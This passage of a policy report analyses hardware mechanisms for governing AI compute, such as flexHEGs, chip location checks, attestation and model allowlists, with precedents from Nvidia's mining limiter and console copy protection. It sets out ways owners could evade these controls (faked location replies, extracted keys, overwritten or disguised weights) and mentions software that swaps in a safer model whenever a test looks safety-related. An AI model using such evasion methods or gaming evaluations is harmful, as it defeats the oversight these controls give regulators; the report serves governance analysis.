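FlexHEGs could keep a model's weights encrypted except on approved devices that keep the model's safeguards on. Like other schemes of this kind, this cannot help once the weights are public. Petrie and colleagues expect flexHEGs to govern only the most compute-intensive work, because determined people will always find some hardware without them. They consider restrictions on very small-scale computation "practically always largely futile".

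The guarantee processor also cannot detect how people use a result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for security flaws, which looks the same on the chip whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them. FlexHEGs, like the instruments that measure a chip's power use, can distinguish permitted from forbidden uses only where the computation differs.

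### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari assessed 20 hardware-related mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rated each mechanism "currently deployable" (working systems exist), "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative", and judged how well it would suit domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a treaty among many, and voluntary action by companies.

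Domestic regulators could start with tools that already work, such as cloud providers' billing records, but the mechanisms most important for a treaty tend to be the least mature. On-chip metering, proof of how a developer trained a model, flexHEGs and embedded off-switches all still need research. By April 2026 nobody had built a flexHEG or a chip with an embedded off-switch, so neither had been tested against physical attack. A system that requires several governments to sign before a training run can start is even further off, and Ansari rates it speculative.

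Physical inspection is one exception to this pattern, because it suits a treaty well and needs no new technology. The ratings are one author's judgement of published work, so chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than the literature shows.

Ansari takes the time required from a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers. They expected leading chip firms to need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and wide enough deployment to take another four years. If work began in January 2027, the mechanisms would therefore be deployed widely enough sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari worries that chipmaking may have spread to more countries by then, which would make it harder to impose a common design. Ansari's pessimistic date for that spread is about 2032, and the optimistic date is about 2036.

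Petrie and Aarne reach a similar total by a different method. Counting from when manufacturers begin serious work, they allow one to four years to add flexHEGs to all the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Simpler versions could come sooner. For example, a data centre could replace its network cards with ones that act as guarantee processors, but an attacker can separate components added later from the chip more easily than ones built into it.

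### Hardware the mechanisms would miss

Petrie and Aarne say that new chips displace old ones in the sense that the old ones, though they still work, are no longer useful for frontier development. Gomes argues that governing new chips is enough, and points out that governments phased out leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals by setting standards for new production while tolerating a transition of several years. As with chip registries, governing only new chips works much better for frontier training than for small-scale use, because an H100 sold in 2024, unlike old petrol, doesn't get used up and can keep running new open models as long as they fit in its memory.

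Firmware updates could bring some of the chips already in use into the system, and remote attestation would show which owners had complied. This would work best for big cloud companies, which need to keep buying chips and have a reputation to protect. But an owner who never asks for support or more chips could skip the update and keep using the machine as before.

Most proposals leave out consumer graphics cards. O'Gara and colleagues note that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them would barely affect the rest of the electronics industry. But such rules would leave all other chips uncontrolled, and some customers have already connected large numbers of Nvidia's gaming cards to train AI, in breach of the company's terms of service. Petrie and colleagues foresee people stockpiling such cards and rely on intelligence agencies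 to catch them. Agencies could plausibly detect a warehouse full of cards, but not one person with a single card.

Ordinary processors would be harder still to cover, because nearly every computer has one. They are slow at AI work, but a server can run even Kimi K3 from its ordinary memory. A licence for graphics chips would not affect that server. It would affect a desktop computer like the Mac Studio, whose processor and graphics unit share one large memory, only if Apple also joined the system.

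States outside an agreement could make chips without these mechanisms. Members could also leave gradually by resuming production of ordinary chips, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, so flexHEGs cannot bind a chipmaking state permanently. Experts disagree about how soon this will matter. Ansari cites one assessment that China's chip industry is "generations behind" in key segments and another that its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Chips well behind the best would be good enough for small-scale use.

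### Abuse, sovereignty and security flaws

A government that can switch off dangerous training runs could also switch off its critics' computers. Ansari lists related worries: large AI companies might influence the licensing body to keep out competitors, and authorities might suppress academic or open-source research. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several rival states to approve every rule, so that none could use the system for its own political ends. They also suggest using flexHEGs only for verification, which would give states no new means of coercion, though a government could still compel owners to report what their chips were doing.

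A further safeguard is a "baseline ruleset" that guarantees some uses even if a licence expires. Petrie and colleagues suggest always allowing clusters too small to do anything highly dangerous. This would protect ordinary owners from arbitrary shutdowns, but it would also protect an office server running a model that an agreement forbids. Mistakes in the ruleset would also be hard to correct, because it is designed to be difficult for authorities to change.

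Countries that import chips also object that an American off-switch would give the US government power over their computing, since most advanced AI chips come from companies in the United States or its allies. The IAEA, by contrast, inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of member states and cannot disable them remotely. Requiring approval from a majority of participating governments would spread the power more widely, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. One game-theoretic study that Ansari cites concludes that strict controls may also backfire by encouraging other states to develop their own chips.

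An attacker who stole the keys used to sign chip licences could issue unlimited licences, and one who destroyed every copy of the keys could permanently disable all the chips that depended on them. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, requiring several bodies to sign each licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Licences lasting several days would give operators time to restore a broken connection.

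Past attempts at secure hardware give reason for caution. Intel's SGX, which creates a protected area inside a processor, suffered a series of attacks that exposed its secrets or made it miscalculate. Ansari replies that the hardware does not have to be unbreakable. To deter companies and criminals, breaking it only has to cost more than complying. A state could probably defeat the protection on any one chip, but doing so to thousands would be slow, and inspectors could look for the damage. This is a good answer for frontier training, which uses thousands of chips, but inspectors would be much less likely to find eight altered chips in an office.

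### Chip-security legislation in the United States

The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering as part of the annual defence bill, covers only location reporting and none of the other three functions: counting operations, limiting speed and switching chips off. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Rehman wrote on 18 November that the final text of the defence bill was due in December.

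Location checks are closer to use than most on-chip mechanisms. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers in known places could check chips around the world, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. O'Gara and colleagues explain how owners might cheat. Delaying a chip's replies does not help much, because a regulator can assume the worst about any chip whose location is unclear. A private fibre or satellite link could make replies arrive faster than the regulator expects, making the chip seem closer than it is. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could have a different chip answer in its place.

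In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

The bill might not lead to any new function on the chip. In Rehman's reading, the Commerce Department would choose among about four kinds of mechanism and could settle for periodic audits.

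## Allowing chips to run only approved models

Location reports, meters and off-switches work the same way whichever model a chip is running. A chip that enforced an allowlist, by contrast, would run only models on an approved list. In principle, this would stop even someone with a clean record and a valid licence for the chip from using it to run an open model they had fine-tuned for fraud.

Restricting chips to approved models is still only a proposal. In a 2025 paper on embedded off-switches, Petrie raises the idea of licences that work only for particular weights, but leaves it to future work. Baker and colleagues discuss "compliance-locked" chips, which would reject forbidden jobs, and say that making them tamper-proof poses major technical challenges. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests setting flexHEG devices to permit only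 certain trusted computations.

### Allowlists and similar controls

Several other controls resemble an allowlist but treat a modified open model differently:

| Control | What the chip runs | What happens to a modified open model |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Only the models on the list | The chip refuses it until someone approves it |
| Blocklist | Everything except the models on the list | It runs, because the new version is not on the list |
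| Licence for a quantity of work | Anything, until the allowance runs out | It runs |
| Secret weights locked to a device | The locked model, and any other model | It runs, because its weights are not secret |

Locking weights to a device protects the model's owner. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) scrambled a model's weights with a key derived from a property of the authorised chip, such as the number of clock cycles it takes to add numbers repeatedly. A different type of chip usually gives a different key, which leaves the model useless. They state that none of their locks provides security by itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a stronger version, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all computation on them internally.

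The most extreme way to limit a chip to one model is to build the model into it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from Taalas that hold one model's weights permanently in their circuits and produce about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. An allowlist would have to similarly restrict chips that can run any model their owner loads.

### How a chip could check a model

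A plausible design, assembled from parts that researchers have described separately, would work as follows:

1. An authority tests a model, computes a hash of its weights, and signs a list entry containing that hash.
2. When the chip starts, code fixed in the hardware checks the signature on the firmware. The firmware then checks the software that will run the model.
3. The owner loads the weights, and the firmware hashes them as they arrive in the chip's memory.
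4. The firmware checks the signature on the list and looks for the hash.
5. If the hash is on the list, the firmware blocks any further writing to that part of memory and lets the model run. If not, it refuses the job.

Without the block on writing, an owner could load an approved model, pass the check and then overwrite the weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a similar gap in existing systems, which usually check a model's files on a computer's main processor and then copy them to the AI chip. An attacker could change the files in between.

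The authority also needs a way to remove a model from the list. If each list has an expiry date, owners cannot keep using an old one indefinitely, but offline chips then need regular updates. If lists expired monthly, a withdrawn model could remain usable for up to a month.

Hashing takes time, but not enough to rule out the design. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs say a main processor needs several minutes to hash a typical 100 GB model. At three minutes per 100 GB, the 1,560 GB of Kimi K3 would take about 47 minutes. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing on the AI chip itself, where the main limit may be how fast the weights reach the chip. At 32 GB a second, their figure for a standard connection, K3 would take about 50 seconds.

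No single chip holds all the weights of a model that size, so the software uses a hash tree. It divides the weights into blocks and hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left. Each chip can hash its own share of the weights, and the final hash identifies the whole model.

Scher and Thiergart describe, as one possible use of a flexHEG, a stricter list that covers whole jobs. One entry might be "Inference on the Llama 70B model on a DGX H100 server", and the authority would issue the exact low-level code for it. Specifying the code as well as the weights leaves the owner less room to cheat, but every software update needs a new entry.

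### Checking from a distance

A chip that enforces a list does not by itself give anyone else evidence of what it is running. Remote attestation could provide that. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, which engineers could extend to weights:

1. The verifier sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip returns a report containing that number, a hash of its firmware and software, and a hash of the weights. It signs the report with a secret key.
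3. The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificates to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It then checks that the random number is the one it sent, so the report cannot be an old one, and compares the hashes with the approved values.

The report shows what the chip had loaded at one moment. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that extends this to later work by hashing a model once at startup and reusing that hash in every later record. Each answer gets a signed record that links the model, the user's input, the standing instructions and the output. If the hardware is sound, a verifier can use the record to check the answer without recomputing it.

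Attestation only provides evidence, which someone must then act on. A regulator could refuse to renew the chip's licence if the report listed an unapproved model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter control for joint training runs: the chips would start a job only after every party had cryptographically approved it.

### What current chips can do

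Data-centre chips already have much of the technology needed to restrict which models they run, because cloud customers want to keep their data secret from the companies that own the computers. Nvidia's version, Confidential Computing, encrypts data as it travels between the main processor and the AI chip and blocks the computer's administrators from reading the AI chip's memory. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this slows inference by less than 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and hardly at all for one with 70 billion.

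Nvidia publishes few details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the workings of the H100 version from patents, open-source code and experiments. Each chip has a unique secret key burned in at the factory. Its attestation report contains 64 records with hashes of parts such as the firmware and settings. The customer's software compares these hashes with reference values from Nvidia and checks that Nvidia has not revoked the chip's certificates. Nvidia therefore already runs a kind of allowlist, but it covers firmware and drivers, not models.

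| Part of the design | Current data-centre chips |
|---|---|
| Firmware that starts only with the manufacturer's signature | Present on the H100 |
| A unique secret key and signed reports | Present on the H100 |
| Encrypted links between several AI chips | Present on Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation; unavailable on the H100 system Gu and colleagues tested |
| A hash of the weights | Absent from the chip's own report, but other protected software can add it |
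| Refusal to run an unlisted model | Absent |

According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a verifier of a Blackwell system checks two reports, one from the AI chip and one from the protected area of the main processor. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting the most valuable models from hostile states, counts this dependence on the main processor as a weakness. It proposes that the AI chip control access to its own memory and check its own code.

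A bigger obstacle is that Confidential Computing relies on the customer's cooperation. It protects the customer from the machine's owner, and the customer's software decides whether to accept the attestation report. The customer can also leave the protection switched off. An allowlist has to work even though both the owner and the customer might try to evade it, and in the office-server case they are the same person.

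People with physical access to the hardware have already defeated attestation on current chips. Commercial products were never designed to withstand the most sophisticated physical attacks, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a trend towards giving up physical protection for speed. Remote attackers have also had vulnerabilities to exploit. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's protective hardware features. A manufacturer can fix some of these with updates, but fixing a flaw in the circuits requires replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

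Broken attestation may be worse than no attestation, since a chip could run a forbidden model while its signed reports listed an approved one. Guards and cameras can make physical attacks difficult in a declared data centre, but an office has no such protection, and its owner has as long as needed to attack the chip.

### Why every modified model gets a new hash

A hash identifies an exact set of numbers, so it is a poor way to recognise a family of related models. A toy example uses a "model" with only four weights. To compute its hash, we write the weights in hundredths, multiply them by 3, 7, 11 and 13 respectively, add the results, and keep the last two digits. For the original weights below, the sum is 156 − 917 + 88 + 3,211 = 2,538, so the hash is 38.

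| Version | Weights | Toy hash |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52, −1.31, 0.08, 2.47 | 38 |
| One weight changed by 0.01 | 0.52, −1.31, 0.09, 2.47 | 49 |
| Quantised to the nearest half | 0.50, −1.50, 0.00, 2.50 | 50 |
| Merged with a LoRA adapter | 0.55, −1.32, 0.14, 2.45 | 80 |

The adapter in the last row is the file of added weights that LoRA produces, and merging adds its corrections to the original weights. All four versions have different hashes, but the size of the difference between two hashes doesn't show how much the models differ. For example, 49 and 50 are adjacent numbers, though they come from quite different changes. Real hashes have about 10^77 possible values, and even the smallest change to a model produces an unrelated hash. A chip with only the original on its list would not run the other three versions, including the first of those three, which would behave almost identically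 to the original.

An adapter kept separate from the original weights can change what the model does without changing the weights' approved hash. A chip that checked only that hash would therefore run the model with any adapter. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* avoids this by hashing the original model and its adapter together.

A strict allowlist would also block all fine-tuning, whether for customer service or fraud, unless it made an exception for training. Full fine-tuning changes the weights at every step, so after one step the chip holds a model that nobody has approved.

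### Approving modified models

The simplest remedy is to submit every modified model for approval. Hashing the models would be easy. Spoczynski and Melara consider a company with 10,000 variants of its models, averaging 50 GB, and estimate that a main processor could hash them all in 50 to 100 hours. Hash trees would save time where a variant shares blocks with its parent, though quantisation changes nearly every block.

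Deciding whether each variant is acceptable would take far more work. If an expert spent one day on each, 10,000 variants would take about 45 years of one person's working time. Each review would also cost more than many of the fine-tuning jobs, since the 70-billion-parameter example earlier cost about $125. Reviewers would also make mistakes, and any harmful model they approved could run on every chip that used the list.

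Another option is to approve the process that produces a modified model. An approved program, running on a chip with attestation, would modify a listed model and sign a certificate for the result. Baker and colleagues describe such certificates, which record the code and data used to produce a model. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure audit trails that could show whether one model is a slightly modified version of another.

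This works well for quantisation, which adds no new information. Anyone with the original weights and the same program can repeat the conversion and should get the same hash. Merging an approved adapter into an approved model is nearly as simple. However, harmless adapters might have unwanted effects in combination, and 20 adapters make 190 possible pairs.

For fine-tuning on new data, the certificate proves much less, because it can be accurate even when an approved program has trained an approved model on harmful examples. The program could screen the data first, but Baker and colleagues warn that people can disguise data, for instance to hide biological sequences. Limiting the amount of data would not help much either, since ten examples have been enough to undo a model's safety training. The certificate also requires people to fine-tune on hardware with attestation, so the many variants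 people have already made elsewhere would have to be fine-tuned again or reviewed separately.

The remaining remedy is to accept any model that is similar enough to an approved one. Comparing weights takes little compute but is misleading. Quantising the toy model changes its four weights by a total of 0.32, while the adapter changes them by only 0.12. A limit loose enough to accept the harmless quantised version would therefore also accept the version with the adapter, whatever the adapter was for.

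Comparing behaviour tests something closer to what a regulator cares about. The tester would put the same questions to both models and look for differences, or test directly for forbidden abilities. This takes computing time and good questions, and a model altered on one narrow topic could pass if none of the questions covered it. Baker and colleagues also point out that a developer's software could switch to a safer model whenever a question seemed related to safety, so the tester would have to examine that software too.

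There seem to be no published error rates for using such tests to enforce an allowlist, but even a fairly accurate test could reject many permitted models. Suppose 100 of 10,000 variants are forbidden, and the test wrongly rejects 5% of the permitted variants and misses 10% of the forbidden ones. It would reject 495 permitted variants and 90 forbidden ones, and approve the other 10 forbidden ones. More than five out of six rejections would be mistakes, and each mistake would need an appeal.

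A workable scheme would probably combine these remedies by certifying conversions automatically and reviewing widely used fine-tuned models individually. This would greatly reduce the number of reviews, but it would do little for a small business that fine-tunes a model on its own records every week, because each new version would still need someone's approval or an imperfect automatic test.

### Why a chip cannot recognise a model

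The design described so far requires the firmware to identify which numbers in memory are a model's weights. But a chip receives only tables of numbers and instructions to multiply and add them. The arithmetic doesn't show whether a table belongs to a language model, since a weather simulation may also multiply large tables of numbers.

Baker and colleagues propose that the chip's user declare where the weights and data are, and that trusted software check this declaration against the code and the movement of data. They acknowledge that a user might disguise weights as something else. They also say that monitoring from outside the chip has an unsolved problem, which is how to confirm from the low-level instructions that a cluster ran only the declared program.

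Approving basic operations instead of models would achieve little, because any useful list would have to include matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work. Thiergart and colleagues raise a related concern, that someone could steal data from a protected chip by combining operations that are each authorised. One solution they suggest is to approve only larger, fixed programs that combine many operations, after checking that none of these programs can leak data, alone or together. The same approach would suit an allowlist, but it would give programmers much less freedom.

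Scientific computing would then need its own rules. If the chip ran only listed programs, a physicist would need approval for each new simulation. But if it also ran any program described as scientific, people could run a language model by describing it that way. Even an approved scientific program could be a loophole if it multiplied any matrices its user supplied. A user could give it a model's weights one layer at a time and do the remaining steps on an ordinary processor, which would be slow but wouldn't break the chip's rules.

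Baker and colleagues list several ways to handle such work. Scientists could move it to ordinary processors, or use neural networks for the same task so that the checks for AI apply. Inspectors could examine the code, or researchers could develop a special check for each common type of simulation. Work that is not sensitive could be open to inspection. A national laboratory with a few large programs could manage all of these, but they would be much harder for a university where hundreds of students write their own programs.

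### Who would control the list

Petrie and colleagues distinguish between rules that a device applies automatically and "discretionary enforcement", where an authority must approve an action before the device performs it. They also describe binding commitments, which a chip's owner accepts voluntarily and cannot withdraw for a set period. An allowlist could take any of these forms. It would be least open to abuse if the chip accepted every model certified to have passed a published test. But because of the problems with testing modified models, officials would probably have to use judgement.

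A common safeguard for off-switches is to require several governments to agree before anyone can use them. The same requirement has a different effect on an allowlist, because no model can run until the governments approve it. If five states must all agree, each can veto anyone's models. If each state independently approves 90% of applications, only 59% would pass under a unanimity rule, compared with 99% under a rule requiring three of the five. A majority rule prevents most deadlocks, but it allows three states to approve a model that the other two consider dangerous.

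An allowlist would favour large developers. A company with three models and a legal department can wait for approval much more easily than a start-up that changes its model every week. Testing could also expose trade secrets, a worry O'Gara and colleagues raise about hardware mechanisms generally. A serious test requires access to the model itself, which reveals far more than a hash does. If established companies advised the authority, they might learn about competitors' products.

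Researchers would have an even harder time, because changing models is much of their work. They may disable part of a model to find out what it does, and each such experiment creates a new set of weights. Safety researchers also deliberately build models with dangerous flaws to test ways of detecting them, and these models would presumably fail any approval test. Thiergart and colleagues address a similar conflict in their draft standard by permitting only signed code on the chips that hold the most valuable weights, and placing research experiments by AI models in separate, confined areas of the network. An allowlist might need a similar exemption for registered laboratories or small models, and someone would have to police it.

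Requiring approval for models puts free expression at risk because language models answer questions about politics, religion and history. The authority that approves them could reject one for its opinions and give safety as the reason. Censorship is easier with an allowlist than with a blocklist, because the authority can block a model by delaying approval, without having to find and name it. China already makes companies register public chatbots with its internet regulator, under rules that also cover political content. A list enforced by chips could extend such control to models people run privately, and the authority could learn from attestation reports who had tried to use a disfavoured model.

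### Where an allowlist would work best

Most of these difficulties shrink in a declared data centre that serves a few large models to many people. With five approved models, three types of chip and a software update every month, the authority would have to approve 180 combinations a year. If customers brought 1,000 models of their own, the figure would be 36,000. A large service also loads a model once and runs it for days or weeks, so a minute of hashing hardly matters. The operator can do its scientific computing and fine-tuning on other machines, and inspectors can watch for tampering.

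The operator may want much of this anyway. Thiergart and colleagues drew up their standard with security staff from leading AI companies, and it requires protected chips to run only signed code to prevent theft and sabotage. The operator would choose what to sign and so would control the allowlist. A verifier could ask for a second signature on each entry, which would be a smaller step than imposing a new system on an unwilling operator.

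In such a data centre, an allowlist would deal with the first test case better than the instruments described earlier, which could easily miss a modified open model. A chip that checks the weights would block the model before it produced any output. The person could still try to misuse an approved model through its instructions and prompts, but would have to get past any safeguards and monitoring the operator had in place.

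The restriction would be much less secure on the office server, even if its chips supported it, because the owner could attack them in private. A personal computer probably wouldn't support it at all. Ordinary clouds, which rent out whole chips for customers to use as they like, fall between these cases and the ideal data centre. An allowlist there would either exclude most of the customers' own models or admit so many that approval would mean little.

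## What Nvidia's mining limiter and copy protection show

No manufacturer has sold an AI chip that blocks unapproved models, so there is no record of how long such a restriction would last. The closest precedent is the limit Nvidia built into its gaming cards in 2021 to discourage cryptocurrency miners. Film studios and console makers have tried for much longer to control what customers do with hardware at home. Some of their protections failed within months, and one held for twelve years.

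### The mining limiter

In early 2021, ordinary buyers could hardly find a gaming card because people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many. A mining computer makes huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and its owner earns coins for correct ones. Each guess requires computing a hash, so miners call their speed the hash rate and measure it in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) estimated that Nvidia's top card earned about $15 a day and noted that professional miners bought cards by the pallet.

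On 18 February Nvidia announced a remedy that would start with its next card, the RTX 3060. The card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Miners could buy a separate line of cards without display outputs.

Smith and Cutress doubted that the limit would last, because a miner who altered one driver could share it with everyone. An Nvidia spokesman replied that the limiter was more than a driver. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, he said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

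Nvidia then released a driver that lifted the limit. On 16 March, less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that a version for developers lacked the complete limiter. The cards accepted this driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew it, but people had already copied it, and it had no expiry date. Some secondary checks still worked, including one that looked for signs of a typical mining computer.

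Nvidia could fix the limiter only in cards it had not yet shipped. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, reports that RTX 3060s sold from mid-May would not work with the faulty driver, probably because Nvidia had blown microscopic fuses in them at the factory. Nvidia also extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, confirmed that cards already sold would keep their full speed.

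The revised limiter lasted longer, but mining software gradually reduced its effect. In August 2021, new software got limited cards back to about 70% of their full speed. TechRadar described one such program, NBMiner, as a workaround that left the limiter in place and helped only with Ethereum's algorithm. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 LHR Graphics Cards Have Been Unlocked* that later software reached 80%.

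On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed on all but two of the limited models. NiceHash reported about 98 MH/s for the RTX 3080 (Mann, *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*), the same speed Smith and Cutress had listed for the unrestricted card. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that an outside test of the RTX 3080 Ti measured 117 MH/s, up from 85–88, though some owners of other cards saw no improvement. Less than two weeks later, NiceHash could get 90% of full speed from the two remaining models (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs*, 2022). Nvidia dropped the limiter from its drivers that October, after Ethereum had stopped using mining.

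The limiter had some effect. Mujtaba says miners avoided the restricted cards at first and came back once they could mine at 70–80% of full speed. Raising the speed from 50% to 70% increases a miner's income by 40%, which can be enough to make a card worth buying. The full bypass came more than 14 months after the first card's release, and by then mining was much less profitable. That delay was useful to Nvidia because the shortage it wanted to relieve was temporary.

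### Recognising a forbidden computation

In a comment under Smith and Cutress's article, their AnandTech colleague Billy Tallis said the difficult part was working out when the card should be locked, not making the lock secure. He contrasted this with Intel's restrictions on running a processor above its rated speed, which are simple because a chip can measure its own speed. Commercial licensing of chip features also avoids the difficulty. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor. The processor only has to check which functions a customer has paid for, not what the customer uses them for.

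Offline licences that count clock cycles also depend on something a chip can measure. An allowlist is more like the mining limiter, because the chip has to identify the computation it is running.

Ethereum mining was an unusually easy computation for Nvidia to recognise. Every miner had to run the same algorithm, because the network rejected results calculated any other way, so miners could disguise their work only within narrow limits. Someone running a language model has far more freedom, because the answers are still useful after the user rounds the weights, changes some of them or reorders the arithmetic. A chip designed to detect a particular forbidden model therefore has no fixed pattern to match.

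An allowlist avoids that search by blocking any program it does not recognise. The mining limiter let unrecognised programs run at full speed, so its mistakes usually benefited the card's owner, whereas an allowlist that fails to recognise a legitimate program stops someone's work.

Blocking legitimate work would also increase demand for a bypass. Nearly all the people who wanted to defeat Nvidia's limiter were miners, because it halved their income. An allowlist on gaming cards would give hobbyists, students and small businesses a similar reason to want a bypass if their harmless modified models had no approval. Most of them could not write one themselves, but they would readily buy one from someone who could.

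### Copy protection that failed, and a console that held

Films on DVDs are encrypted, and each player holds a key to decrypt them. In 1999 a program called DeCSS defeated this system. American law in principle made such tools a crime, but the code spread through websites and newsgroups and even appeared on T-shirts, according to *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft. The paper calls such a system weak against "break-once, break everywhere" attacks, because what someone learns by breaking one device can be used to break all the others. It says most commercial protection systems had this weakness and typically lasted for months to years.

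The security of Microsoft's first Xbox console, released in November 2001, failed quickly for a similar reason. The console was meant to run only software that Microsoft had approved, and it relied on a secret key hidden in its chips. By May 2002, Huang had recovered the key after three weeks of spare-time work, using custom circuit boards that cost about $50 each, as he describes in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (2002). Every console held the same key, so recovering it from one compromised them all. Huang concluded that manufacturers should assume users will eventually learn any secrets shipped in hardware.

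The Xbox One, launched in 2013, did much better. In his 2019 talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Microsoft's Tony Chen said that hackers had modified every earlier games console to play pirated games, but that nobody had done this to the Xbox One in almost six years. He explained that Microsoft had designed the console to resist attacks by its owner. Its processor treats all data from the hard drive, and even from main memory, as untrustworthy.

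Updates added a further defence. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, Microsoft signed each layer of the console's software separately and tied it to keys that changed over time. Breaking one version did not let an attacker run later updates or games. The only critical part that updates could not replace was a very small start-up program fixed in the processor.

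The protection eventually failed in that program. In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated what TechSpot calls the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. Microsoft cannot repair consoles it has already sold, but TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* says the attack works only on the original model and is too complex for widespread use.

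| System | Where the secrets were | Updates after a break | Online checks | Did one break serve everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVDs | Keys in every player | Could not protect discs already sold | None | Yes, as a download |
| First Xbox | The same key in every console | Could not change the start-up code in consoles already sold | None for offline play | Largely, because the key was shared |
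| Mining limiter | Nvidia kept its signing key, but signed a faulty driver | New cards refused the faulty driver; older ones still accepted it | None | Yes, as a download for most models |
| Xbox One | Changing keys, protected by a custom processor | Could replace everything except the start-up code | For updates and online play | No, it takes difficult physical work on each console |

These systems differed in several ways, so it is hard to say how much each difference mattered. The clearest pattern, shown in the last column, is that protection soon became of little use to its maker when a break could be distributed as a file or a shared key. The Xbox One was eventually broken, but the break left most consoles unaffected.

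The Xbox One probably also went unbroken for so long because Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, so hobbyists who wanted only that had no need to break the console. Microsoft could also manage the work of approving software, since a console runs a modest number of commercial games and customers don't alter them every week. The Xbox One in effect enforced an allowlist for twelve years, but under conditions that would suit few AI chips.

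The record also covers only public breaks. Console hackers usually want recognition, and NiceHash wanted customers, so both announced their successes. A criminal or an intelligence agency that had broken the Xbox One in 2016 would have had good reason to keep it secret.

### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

Data-centre AI chips should be easier to protect than consumer products in some respects. There are fewer of them and they cost far more, so a manufacturer can afford better protection for each one. A physical attack would also be slow to repeat on a large scale, as Petrie suggests. If a skilled technician needed one hour per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would take about five years of working time, though unlocking the eight chips in an office server would take only a working day.

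Inspectors could check the hardware in a declared data centre for damage, so it may be enough for the hardware to show that someone has tampered with it. Nuclear inspectors already rely on seals that a determined person can break but cannot easily restore. A console's protection has to stop the attack itself, because nobody visits people's homes to check whether they have opened their consoles.

Laws would help mainly against companies. NiceHash could advertise its bypass openly, which a cloud provider bound by a treaty could not do. The same was true of file sharing. Biddle and colleagues found that legal threats shut down central music servers and Napster, and that corporations quickly removed pirated files from their networks. But the law did not stop DeCSS, because thousands of people had copies.

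A purpose-built off-switch should also work better than the mining limiter, which Nvidia had to add to a product that was about to go on sale. But nobody has built such an off-switch yet, so comparing a proposed design with the limiter Nvidia sold unfairly favors the off-switch.

AI chips are also harder to protect because the attackers may be governments, whereas miners and console hackers were mostly companies and hobbyists. O'Gara and colleagues say that protection against tampering may need to hold against state-level attackers, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) warns that commercial chip security typically aims for less. The Xbox One's protection held against its owners for years, but no state is known to have tried very hard to break it.

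There is also more money at stake. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limiter could make about $5 a day in profit. A smuggled H200 with an expired licence would earn nothing, but with the lock removed it could bring in about $100 a day at the median rental price given earlier. Although that figure is revenue rather than profit, it suggests that smugglers would pay far more per chip for a bypass than miners would have.

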